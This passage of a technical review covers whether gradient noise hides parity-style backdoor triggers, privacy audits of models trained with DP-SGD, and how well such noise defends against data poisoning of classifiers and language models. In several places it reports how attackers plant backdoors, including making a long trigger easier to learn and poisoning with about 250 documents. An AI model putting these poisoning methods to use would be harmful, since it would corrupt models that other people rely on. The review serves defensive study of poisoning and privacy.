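Later work has extended these results to longer inputs and more efficient training. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports experiments on parities of 2 bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. Ordinary training on such problems can lead to "grokking", in which a network memorises its training set and only much later does well on new data. Networks trained with a modified form of gradient descent usually did well on new data after a few passes over the training set. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient value can learn a k-bit parity on d-bit inputs in about log d steps, with batches of about d^(k−1) examples. For 3 bits out of 100, that is around 10,000 examples per batch, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

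Larger models and more data don't always help, however. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of fully connected layers, on parities of half the input bits, in some cases with wrong labels. Transformers coped better with the wrong labels, which MLPs were more prone to fit. But transformers struggled with long parities even with plenty of data, while MLPs kept improving as the data grew. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting, a different learning rate and extra measures against overfitting.

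The transformers did worse when Paren doubled their width and training steps and increased the number of training examples from 8,000 to 240,000. The smaller setup used each example about 320 times, and the larger one only about 21 times. With large datasets, accuracy on the training data also stayed low, so the problem was slow learning, not overfitting. When Paren kept the number of passes at 320 for every dataset size, the effect was weaker but didn't vanish.

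### Labels for the intermediate steps

The proofs that noise hides parities assume that the learner sees only the final label. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed how much this assumption matters with a task made of easy parts. Each input was k small images, each of a line sloping up or down, and the label was the parity of the number of downward slopes. One network gave each image a score, and a second network combined the scores.

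Networks trained only on the final label succeeded with one or two images but made no progress with three or more in 20,000 steps. When the loss also penalised wrong answers about each slope, they learned within 2,500 steps, even with three or more images. A single slope gives no information about the parity of three slopes unless the other two are also known. At the starting weights, the signal in the first network's last layer was so weak for three or more images that sampling noise and rounding could hide it completely. The label for each slope avoids this problem because it correlates with simple features of one image.

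Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call chain of thought. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) analysed a simplified version with a one-layer transformer. The model computes an eight-bit parity through seven two-bit parities. It first computes the parities of four pairs of bits, then combines these into two results, and finally into one.

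If training supplies the correct result of every earlier step, the model can learn any such parity in a single gradient update. If the model has to build on its own intermediate results, it needs a logarithmic number of updates and extra data for checking those results. If training supplies only the final label, exponentially small adversarial errors in the gradient still prevent learning. This was already known for the population gradient. Kim and Suzuki extended it to a finite, though exponentially large, training set for parities on a constant fraction of the bits.

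Each step is easy because the signal from a two-bit parity shrinks only polynomially as inputs get longer. The network's activation function also helps by turning the average of two bits directly into their parity, so training only has to find which two positions to read.

Revealing only part of the reasoning can also make a parity easier to learn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describes a three-bit parity in which the revealed part already accounts for one bit. Learning the remaining two-bit parity takes about L examples for inputs of L bits, instead of about L² (for 1,000 bits, a thousand examples instead of a million). *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all input bits with chain of thought, and a much weaker one without it. An attacker who wanted a model to learn a long parity as a trigger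 could make it easier to learn by writing the intermediate results into the poisoned examples.

### Starting weights and the full parity

Cross-predictability and the counting argument apply only to targets from a large family. There is only one parity of all d input bits, so neither rules out learning this "full parity". *Learning High-Degree Parities* shows that whether a model learns it depends on the starting weights.

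If a neuron's 50 weights all start at +1 or −1, and the input bits differ from them in m places, the neuron's total input is 50 − 2m, which determines m. Flipping any bit changes m by one and also flips the full parity. Whether m is even or odd therefore gives the full parity, up to a reversal that is fixed for each neuron, and the next layer only has to learn a pattern that alternates with m.

With a capped version of ReLU, a network of about d² neurons can learn the parity of all d bits in one step of gradient descent, even with added noise of order 1/d on each gradient value. For 50 bits, ignoring constants, that is 2,500 neurons and noise of 0.02. By contrast, exponentially small noise is enough to hide the parity of an unknown random half of the bits. The ICLR 2025 version of *Learning High-Degree Parities* also covers parities that leave out a few of the bits.

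Gaussian starting weights remove this advantage because the neuron's total input no longer determines m. For a two-layer ReLU network with these starting weights and the correlation loss, the paper proves that noisy gradient descent stays exponentially close to 50% accuracy for any polynomial number of steps, provided the noise is at least inverse-polynomial in d.

The experiments trained networks with three hidden layers on 50-bit inputs, using ordinary SGD and the hinge loss. Networks with starting weights of exactly ±1 learned the full parity. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 to those weights still allowed some learning, but not on longer inputs, and more noise prevented learning. So did setting a fifth of the weights to zero, or drawing the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2. All these changes affect only the starting weights, so the experiments don't show how much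 gradient noise would prevent learning.

The negative proof uses a measure called gradient alignment, which works for a single known target. It is the average squared distance between the population gradient on the true labels and the population gradient on random labels, taken over random starting weights. Suppose it stays below ε even after adding any amount of noise that could build up in the weights during training. With gradient noise of standard deviation τ, accuracy after T steps is then at most

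½ + T · √ε / (2τ)

If the alignment ε is 10⁻²⁰ and τ is 0.001, the limit after a million steps is 55%. In principle, a developer worried about one specific trigger could use this test. But measuring such a small alignment from data would take around 10²⁰ examples, so the developer would have to calculate it instead. The theorem also covers only the correlation loss.

### Examples that follow one another

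Most of the proofs also assume that examples are independent of each other. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026), in *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, studied inputs that form a random walk, in which each example matches the previous one except that one randomly chosen bit may flip. If the label changes, the bit that flipped must be in the hidden subset. A hidden subset of 5 bits out of 50 has 2.1 million possibilities, but if a flip occurs nine times out of ten, all five relevant bits have flipped at least once after about 127 examples on average.

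Gradient training can use the same information. Cornacchia and colleagues used a loss that compares the change in the network's output between consecutive examples with the change in the label. They proved that a two-layer network trained with this loss can learn a parity of fixed length from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. In their experiments on parities of 5 out of 50 bits, a deeper network trained on one example at a time reached high accuracy on random-walk data but learned essentially nothing from independent examples. The ordinary squared loss also worked on the random walk, sometimes better than the special loss, although no proof covers that case.

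Large batches wash out the order of the examples. For noisy SGD with a standard loss and batches of B consecutive examples, Cornacchia and colleagues extended Abbe and Sandon's theorem to show that accuracy is at most

½ + (T · √M · A / (2τ)) · (CP + d/(pB))^(1/4)

Here M is the size of the network, A is the cap on gradient values, CP is the cross-predictability and p is the chance of a flip at each step. With independent examples, the last term is 1/B, so batches of random-walk data must be d/p times as large for the same guarantee. The bound has little practical use. For a network whose size is proportional to d, it rules out learning in a linear number of steps only for parities of at least seven bits and batches of more than d⁷ examples, which is about 780 billion for 50-bit inputs.

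Structure within each example can also help. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), a standard two-layer network learned the parity of three hidden variables from inputs whose many features fall into clusters. Real data contain both kinds of structure. For example, comparing two versions of a program that differ in one line can show which line causes a failure, much as flipping a single bit can show that it belongs to the subset.

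### A language model that writes programs

Gradient noise has no effect on a learner that doesn't use gradients, such as the one in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026; first posted October 2025). This method gives a language model 100 labelled examples and asks for a program that fits them, without changing the model's weights. The model proposes up to five programs, and the method tests each one on another 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

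The table gives the percentage of new 100-bit inputs that each method labelled correctly. In the last column, the label is a parity computed with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input.

| Method | 3 of 100 bits | 10 of 100 bits | All 100 bits | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD from random weights, best of three models | 54.3 | 51.3 | 52.2 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning, best of three pretrained models | 51.0 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
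| GPT-5-Thinking with tools, answering directly | 75.0 | 79.0 | 99.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5-Thinking writing programs, no tools | 50.1 | 50.4 | 100 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5-Thinking writing programs, with tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50.1 |

A 10-bit parity on 100-bit inputs can depend on any of 1.7 × 10¹³ sets of bits. Each label can rule out half of the remaining sets, so about 44 labels are enough in principle to identify the right one. Gradient training failed even with far more data. BLOOM-75M, a small language model that Singhal and colleagues trained from scratch, fitted 100,000 examples perfectly but got only 50.7% of new inputs right.

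GPT-5-Thinking could run code with its tools. Without them it found only the full parity, which involves no hidden subset, so it probably found the hidden subsets by running a search or Gaussian elimination on the examples. Gradient noise that keeps a model from learning a long parity in its weights can't stop it from finding the subset with code.

The method works only if at least one proposal is close to the right program. If one proposal in ten is good, 36 proposals include a good one about 98% of the time. A random guess at which 10 of 100 bits are in the parity has a one in 17 trillion chance of being right, so no practical number of random proposals would help. A language model raises the odds because it has already learned what a parity is and how to search for one. This wasn't enough for the SHA-256 task, where every method stayed near chance.

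### What a pretrained model already knows

The usual impossibility proofs assume that the starting network contains no hint about the target function and that the examples have no structure that gives it away. Both assumptions may fail for a pretrained model. It has learned features from a huge amount of text, and the data for further training may contain worked solutions, near-duplicates and other helpful patterns.

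Even a modest hint can mean that the proofs no longer rule out fast learning. Suppose a trigger is a parity of 10 bits out of 100, and the model's existing features already narrow the possible positions to 15. The number of candidates falls from 1.7 × 10¹³ to 3,003. At a tolerance of one in a thousand, the counting argument allows a single query to cover all 3,003, so it no longer rules out learning the trigger almost immediately.

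Pretraining doesn't always provide such a hint. When Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models of one to two billion weights on 200 examples, accuracy on all the parity tasks stayed between 50% and 52%. On the task of detecting a fixed nine-bit pattern anywhere in the input, the best fine-tuned model reached 61.5%, compared with 51.5% for the best model trained from random weights. Pretraining on text may therefore help with local patterns without making parities any easier. The models were small and had few examples, so the result doesn't show what a much larger model could learn from fine-tuning.

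The length of a trigger is therefore a poor measure of how well noise would hide it. A long parity of arbitrary bits may be nearly impossible to learn from gradients, while an equally long rule built from concepts the model already represents may be easy.

### Limits of small artificial tasks

A flat accuracy curve in a small experiment doesn't prove that learning is impossible. The 2017 runs stopped after a limited time, and the networks trained by Barak and colleagues seemed to learn nothing until just before they succeeded. Those successes are also limited evidence, because Barak and colleagues counted a setting as successful if a fifth of the trials worked at the best of four learning rates.

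Small experiments are also an unreliable guide to larger ones. Barak and colleagues found that the number of training steps grew faster on longer inputs than results on short inputs had suggested, and Paren's transformers performed worse when the model, the dataset and the training time all grew together. Neither result shows what would happen in a language model with billions of weights.

These training runs used standard optimisers or variants of them, with no deliberately added gradient noise. They show that training can either succeed or fail in the presence of sampling noise, but not how much added noise would change the outcome.

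It is also unclear how often real tasks resemble parities. Barak and colleagues leave open how far language processing and programming contain parity-like searches.

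## Measurements on models trained with privacy noise

Differential privacy provably limits what a model can reveal about any one record. To find out what real models reveal, researchers plant secrets in training data, search for copied text and attack the finished models. They also measure how much the noise reduces accuracy.

### Planted secrets in a small language model

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the standard test. They put a canary, a made-up secret such as "The random number is 281265017", into 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a network of about 600,000 weights to predict the next character. They then ranked all billion nine-digit numbers by the probability that the model assigned to each, and defined

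exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A secret ranked first among a billion candidates has an exposure of about 30. A secret the model has never seen is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its exposure is below 1 half the time.

After ordinary training, the canary came first even though the dataset contained it only once. A search that followed the likeliest digits first found it in about 100,000 queries. Across many models, this kind of extraction always worked when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (Estimates can exceed 30 because they come from a fitted curve.)

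Stopping training early wouldn't have helped much, because in a run on 5% of the data, exposure peaked when the model did best on new text. Weight decay and dropout, two common measures against overfitting, didn't prevent extraction. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits didn't either, but that doesn't test the effect of rounding gradients during training.

DP-SGD did prevent it. Carlini and colleagues mostly combined it with RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight.

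| Training method | Proven ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp, no privacy | None | 1.17 | 31.0, extracted |
| RMSProp, private | 10⁹ | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| RMSProp, private | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| RMSProp, private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| RMSProp, private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| Plain SGD, no privacy | None | 1.86 | 9.5 |

Exposure was only 2.8 in the run with an ε of a billion, a value too large to guarantee any privacy. An unseen canary would score at least that high about 14% of the time, so the result is consistent with no memorisation. All the private runs scored above 1, so there may be a slight effect, but their scores were far below the level at which extraction works.

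The noise may not account for the whole effect. Every private run also capped the gradients, and the cap alone limits how far an unusual record can move the weights. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also used only one canary, so some other record may have leaked more.

The amount of other training data also affects memorisation. Carlini and colleagues trained Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, on more than a billion word sequences and inserted canaries up to 10,000 times. Canaries inserted 10,000 times had an exposure of only about 10, and those with very few copies showed no sign of memorisation.

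Researchers still use exposure to measure memorisation in much larger models. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned language models because it can detect slight memorisation even when the model never prints the secret.

### Sampling noise on its own

In the model trained with plain SGD, the canary had an exposure of 9.5, which puts it among the top 1.4 million of a billion candidates. That is too low for extraction, but a canary absent from the training data would rank that high only about once in 700 tries. This model also learned the least about ordinary text of any in the table. The model trained using RMSProp without privacy noise also had sampling noise, but it learned far more and memorised the canary completely.

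*An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) estimated ε for this randomness. The method compares how much the trained model varies from run to run with how much it depends on one example. For logistic regression, a simple model with a convex loss, the estimates on four datasets ranged from 3.95 to 23.10. Using the measured influence of an example instead of a theoretical limit on it lowered the estimates to between 1.25 and 4.22.

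Sampling noise can therefore give measurable privacy, but these numbers are specific to four datasets and depend on assumptions about the training process, so they are not a differential privacy guarantee. More practically, the study proposed counting the randomness already in SGD and adding only the extra noise needed to reach the target ε. On logistic regression, this gave more accurate models than existing private methods with the same target ε.

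### VaultGemma, a language model with private pretraining

Fine-tuning a model privately protects only the fine-tuning data. The model may already have memorised personal details during pretraining, which uses most of its training text. Google therefore trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, using DP-SGD from the first step. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma* as the largest open-weight language model trained this way.

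The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not a whole document or everything about one person. Long documents span several sequences. The data pipeline could also sample a document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record, so ε rises to 14 for seven copies together. δ is also less strict than it looks, because 13 trillion tokens make about 13 billion sequences, and δ is slightly more than one divided by that number.

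Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The noise multiplier was 0.61, so the noise on the sum of the gradients was smaller, in any one direction, than the cap on a single sequence's contribution. But the noise covered a billion weights, and its total length on the average gradient of a batch was about 4% of the cap. With a batch of 1,000 and the same multiplier, it would have been 19 times the cap, and training would probably have failed.

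The small multiplier can still protect a sequence because each sequence appears in only about four batches during training. Together, those appearances can push the weights in any direction by at most about 4 caps, while the accumulated noise in that direction is about 194 caps. By this rough calculation, about 50 of the 13 billion sequences would have to push in the same direction at full strength to match the noise.

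To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues gave each model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted exact matches and also near matches, where at most 10% differed. They found neither in VaultGemma, but every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised a detectable share. The ordinary models were also trained with sampling noise, which wasn't enough to prevent copying.

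Finding no matches in a million attempts suggests that the true rate for such passages is below about three in a million. It doesn't rule out memorisation that appears only with longer prompts or a more effective attack. VaultGemma is a weaker model, so it is worse at continuing any text, but that alone is unlikely to explain finding no matches at all.

The next table compares percentage scores on four benchmarks. Gemma 3 1B is an ordinary model of the same size, and GPT-2 is an older one with 1.5 billion weights.

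| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 25 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
| SIQA, social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given | 33 |
| TriviaQA, recalling facts | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | About 0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe.

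Private fine-tuning has been done on larger models than private pretraining. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion weights. VaultGemma is the only privately pretrained language model the paper names.

### How private training scales

Private training changes the best use of a computing budget. For *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights. They used batches of 1,024 examples and 18 levels of noise, then calculated which combinations of ε, batch size and dataset size would produce each level of noise on the average gradient.

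The best private models were much smaller than ordinary ones. With 100 million people each contributing one record and a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was around 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Ordinary training is often considered efficient at about 20 tokens per weight, but for private training with ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 100,000. VaultGemma's run falls within this range, at about 53,000 tokens per weight, or 53 trillion in total, counting repeats.

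Extra computing power also stops helping at some point. With 100 million records and ε = 1, reaching the lowest loss took about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million weights, and more computation brought little or no improvement. A larger batch dilutes the noise in the average, but it also uses each record more often, so the same guarantee requires more noise. To reduce the loss further, a developer has to collect more data or accept a higher ε. McKenna and colleagues estimated that training a billion-weight model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

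Training with privacy noise still differs from ordinary training when the guarantee is very weak. At ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against someone trying to learn whether a record was in the data, the best number of tokens per weight still followed a pattern closer to the one at ε = 1 than to the one without noise.

Most of the large-batch results in this work were calculated, not measured in training runs. The calculations assume that batch size affects the loss mainly by changing the amount of noise in the average gradient. A revised version of the scaling law predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%, which gives this approach some support.

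### Estimating leakage by attack

A proven ε is an upper limit on leakage, and a privacy audit estimates a lower limit by attacking the training procedure. The auditor trains some models with a canary and others without it, then guesses from each model whether the canary was in its training data. Suppose the auditor guesses that it was for 40% of the models trained with the canary and 5% of those trained without it. If δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(0.40/0.05), or about 2.1.

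Auditors also have to allow for chance. Even if an attack makes no mistakes on 200 models of each kind, its true error rates could still be about 1.5%, at 95% confidence for each rate. The audit can therefore establish an ε of at most about 4.2. Some published audits use less strict statistics and report larger values.

The results depend heavily on what the attacker can do. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues let the attacker see every noisy update and insert any gradients it chose. Their estimates nearly matched the proven ε, even on ordinary datasets that no attacker had chosen. Because they knew the noise was Gaussian, they could infer the probability of rare outcomes from common ones, and they needed only two training runs instead of thousands.

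An attacker who sees only the finished model usually learns less. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) strengthened this attack by choosing the worst starting weights they could construct. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) kept ordinary starting weights and planted unusual images, such as mislabeled ones. In the table, MNIST is a set of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs.

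| Audit | Data | Proven ε | Measured lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, worst-case starting weights | 1,000 MNIST records | 10 | 7.21 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, worst-case starting weights | All of MNIST | 10 | 6.48 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, worst-case starting weights | All of CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4.96 |
| Modi and colleagues, image along the direction in which the data vary least | MNIST | 10 | 3.46 |
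| Modi and colleagues, image along the direction in which the data vary least | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.93 |
| Modi and colleagues, wrongly labelled image | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.47 |

These differences are larger than they look because ε is an exponent. An ε of 10 allows one record to make an outcome up to 22,000 times as likely, while an ε of 4.96 allows about 140 times and an ε of 0.47 allows 1.6 times.

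Audits of language models can give even lower values. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an estimate of 0.086 for Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion weights, at a proven ε of 5.

### Why measured leakage falls short of the limit

The proof assumes an attacker who sees every update, but most real attackers see only the final weights or the model's answers. Later steps add noise and move the weights, which can hide what an earlier step revealed. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) gives a heuristic formula for how much leaks to an attacker who sees only the final model. The formula was a good predictor of the leakage that audits found in image classifiers and in versions of Gemma 2 fine-tuned with privacy noise.

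The proof also covers the worst possible record and starting weights, but real records seldom produce gradients that keep their full length and always point the same way. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a review of this research, describes evidence that models with the same formal guarantee can leak very different amounts depending on the training settings the developer chooses.

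Another possibility is that the attack was weak. Canary design has a large effect on the result. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, point out that random gibberish may be too strange for a model to learn if fine-tuning trains only a small set of added weights, so an audit with such canaries could miss real leakage. They instead had a language model write unusual but coherent text. These canaries were easier to detect and reconstruct after fine-tuning, mostly in tests without privacy noise.

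Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that discards the most unusual examples of each class during training, up to a tenth of the data. The measured values for the canaries in the table above fell to zero. The researchers proved that the filtered method keeps the original guarantee of ε = 10 but couldn't prove a better one. The filter may have reduced the true leakage, or a stronger attack may still detect leakage that this audit missed.

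A low audit result is therefore evidence only about the attacks the auditors tried. But if the measured lower limit exceeds the proven upper limit, the software has a bug. Nasr and colleagues found errors in code for private training this way.

### Rare groups and unusual examples

Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov reported in 2019 that models trained with DP-SGD lose more accuracy on under-represented groups than on common ones.

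Both the gradient cap and the noise in DP-SGD limit what a model learns from rare groups. Suppose the cap is 1, and examples from a common group have gradients of length 0.5 while those from a rare group, which the model handles badly, have gradients of length 5. The cap doesn't change the common group's gradients, but it cuts the rare group's to a fifth of their length. The noise then hides more of the rare group's remaining signal, because it comes from few records. This fits Feldman's theory that a learner has to memorise some rare examples to do well on long-tailed data.

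Filters raise a similar concern, since a real but unusual patient record may look like a canary. Modi and colleagues found that their filter did little extra harm to minority groups when the groups were large enough or the filter removed few examples.

Language models show the same weakness with rare facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over a set of invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it learned only facts that appeared 60 times per pass, and at ε of 13 or below it learned none.

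The guarantee doesn't require this, because for 60 copies at ε = 13 it sets no useful limit on what the model may learn. DP-SGD blocked these facts because its noise and cap were too much for this small training run. A run with far more data and larger batches might do better. The test used only five facts at each frequency, so the thresholds are rough.

### Verbatim text, facts and skills

VaultGemma copied none of the tested passages but still answered many benchmark questions, so noise that prevents verbatim copying doesn't prevent all learning. It is harder to tell which kinds of knowledge the noise affects most. VaultGemma's score on TriviaQA is less than a third of Gemma 3's, which suggests that the noise badly harms the learning of facts, but VaultGemma also scores much lower on choosing how a passage continues.

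Ramesh and colleagues tested factual accuracy more closely by asking models to write encyclopedia articles and using another language model to check each claim against the real article. On topics in AI, 43% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 1B and 49% for Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 2B used the same mix of training data as VaultGemma but has about twice as many weights. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2, which OpenAI released before the real articles existed.

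They also fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, on about 20,000 articles that weren't in its training data. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Weaker noise (ε = 16) removed most of this gain, leaving the share at 33.8%, and stronger noise (ε = 8) removed all of it, leaving the share at 31.6%. On science topics, which the model had probably already learned more about, private fine-tuning kept about a third of the gain.

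The private models often wrote something false where they had failed to learn a fact, rather than leaving it out. Their next-word probabilities were more spread out, which makes wrong words more likely. Ordinary test loss didn't reveal the problem, because privately fine-tuned models often predicted the real science articles better than the ordinary model did, even though they made more false claims in the articles they wrote.

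Privacy noise during fine-tuning can stop a model learning new facts, but in one test it had no significant effect on what GPT-J already knew. Models fine-tuned with and without noise were about equally accurate on 250 articles from GPT-J's original training data.

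## Tests of noise against planted data and unwanted behaviour

Developers use DP-SGD to protect secrets, but its limit on the influence of single records might also stop a few malicious records from changing how a model behaves. Researchers test this by planting bad examples in training data and measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. They also measure how much the defence reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

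### Capping and noise tested separately

DP-SGD caps the length of each example's gradient and adds noise, and early studies disagreed about which stops attacks. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, varied the cap and the noise one at a time. They had noticed that poisoned examples tend to have unusually long gradients. During one successful attack, the gradients of poisoned examples averaged about 7.5 times the length of ordinary ones, and DP-SGD reduced the ratio to 1.1.

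In their simplest test, the attacker planted a single example to make a model misclassify one chosen input. The table shows the attack's success rates and, in brackets, the accuracy lost as a share of the original accuracy.

| Data | No defence | Cap only | Cap and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 46.6% | 9.3% (under 10%) | 9.0% (under 10%) |
| Clothing images | Not given | 1.3% (4%) | 0% (under 10%) |
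| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50.0% | 21.0% (48%) | 21.2% (15%) |

The cap provides nearly all the protection here. On the photographs, adding noise did not change the success rate but, oddly, reduced the loss of accuracy.

Capping gradients alone fails once the attacker can plant several examples, because five capped gradients that point the same way can still add up to five times the cap, and only noise can obscure the sum. On the shopping records, such attacks succeeded more than 94% of the time at every cap tested, although the strictest cap raised the average number of planted examples needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Adding noise cut the success rate to 7% and raised the average number needed to 27.5, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy.

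Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, tested noise and capping separately. Their private method adds noise once, to the loss function, and uses no cap. They planted five mislabelled copies of a handwritten digit and measured how far the loss on that digit rose above its level in a clean model. With the private method at ε = 1, the median rise was 16.5 times as large as with no defence. Capping without noise did better. At the best cap, the median rise was about a quarter of that with no defence, though capping helped in only 60% of cases.

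The noise itself probably caused much of the harm in the private models, because the digits most exposed to poisoning were also the ones that noise most often made the model misclassify. Errors caused by noise matter to a developer who wants the digits classified correctly, but they matter less to one who fears a backdoor, since an attacker doesn't control them.

Attackers can also adapt to the gradient cap or the noise. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) found that many standard attacks do much worse under capping, even with no noise, but described attacks built to withstand it. *Witches' Brew* (2020) kept the cap fixed while raising the noise, and reported that an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare for it. That test capped the batch's average gradient instead of each example's gradient, so it didn't test full DP-SGD.

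### From six poisoned records to thousands

Later studies mostly used backdoors. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs. When the attacker poisoned half of one class and there was no defence, the backdoor worked 98.1% of the time and the model was about 91% accurate on clean images. When the attacker poisoned only a tenth of the class, about 500 images, DP-SGD with ε = 2 held the success rate to at most 1%, and accuracy was 88.7%.

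Group privacy gives no useful limit for 500 records at ε = 2, so this protection came from how DP-SGD behaved in practice rather than from its guarantee. Razmi and colleagues trained only the last layers of a pretrained network, which may have made the trigger harder to learn. The best defence in their tests used no noise. It trained 200 models on separate parts of the data and used their votes to choose labels for a new model, discarding any label without a clear majority.

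For text, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, reported that private training greatly reduced or eliminated the effect of poisoning, with a small loss of accuracy. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, showed how much this protection depends on the number of poisoned records. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion weights, to classify 67,349 short texts as positive or negative. Without poisoned records or private training, the model was 95.8% accurate.

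| Poisoned records | Success, no defence | Success, ε = 8 | Success, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

DP-SGD would have looked like an excellent defence if tested only with 67 records, but useless if tested only with 3,367. Waheed and colleagues link this pattern to group privacy, which does predict weaker protection as the number of records grows. However, the group privacy formula gives no useful limit even for 67 records at ε = 1, so DP-SGD again did better than its guarantee. The success rates barely differ between ε = 1 and ε = 8, so much of the protection may come from capping the gradients, but the comparison has no run with capping alone.

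A simple filter that deletes words a language model flags as out of place worked better against large attacks. It held the attack's success rate at 7% to 8% regardless of the number of poisoned records, and lowered accuracy by about two points. The trigger in this test was a meaningless string, which is the easiest kind for such a filter to catch.

Noise can hurt performance more when fine-tuning has to teach a new skill. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), DP-SGD with ε = 4 reduced the attack's success to zero but removed more than half of the model's gain from fine-tuning. The attacker in that study supplied the model's code and could have switched DP-SGD off. When many participants share training, privacy noise may also hide the statistical signs that other defences use to recognise poisoned updates, according to *Your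 Privacy My Cloak* (2026).

### Why a per-record guarantee doesn't cover 250 documents

An attacker who writes web pages for a model to train on can plant more than a handful. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

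The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack. One likely reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so they produce little sampling noise in the weights that respond to the trigger. Added Gaussian noise does affect those weights, so in principle it could hide the signal from the planted documents.

The guarantee itself gives no protection against such a set. For 250 records to have a combined ε of 2, each would need an ε of 0.008, far stricter than anything developers use in deep learning. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which would fill at least 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. At ε = 2 per sequence, their combined ε is at least 820. By the rough calculation earlier, about 50 sequences could match the accumulated noise, so 410 could reach about eight times its size.

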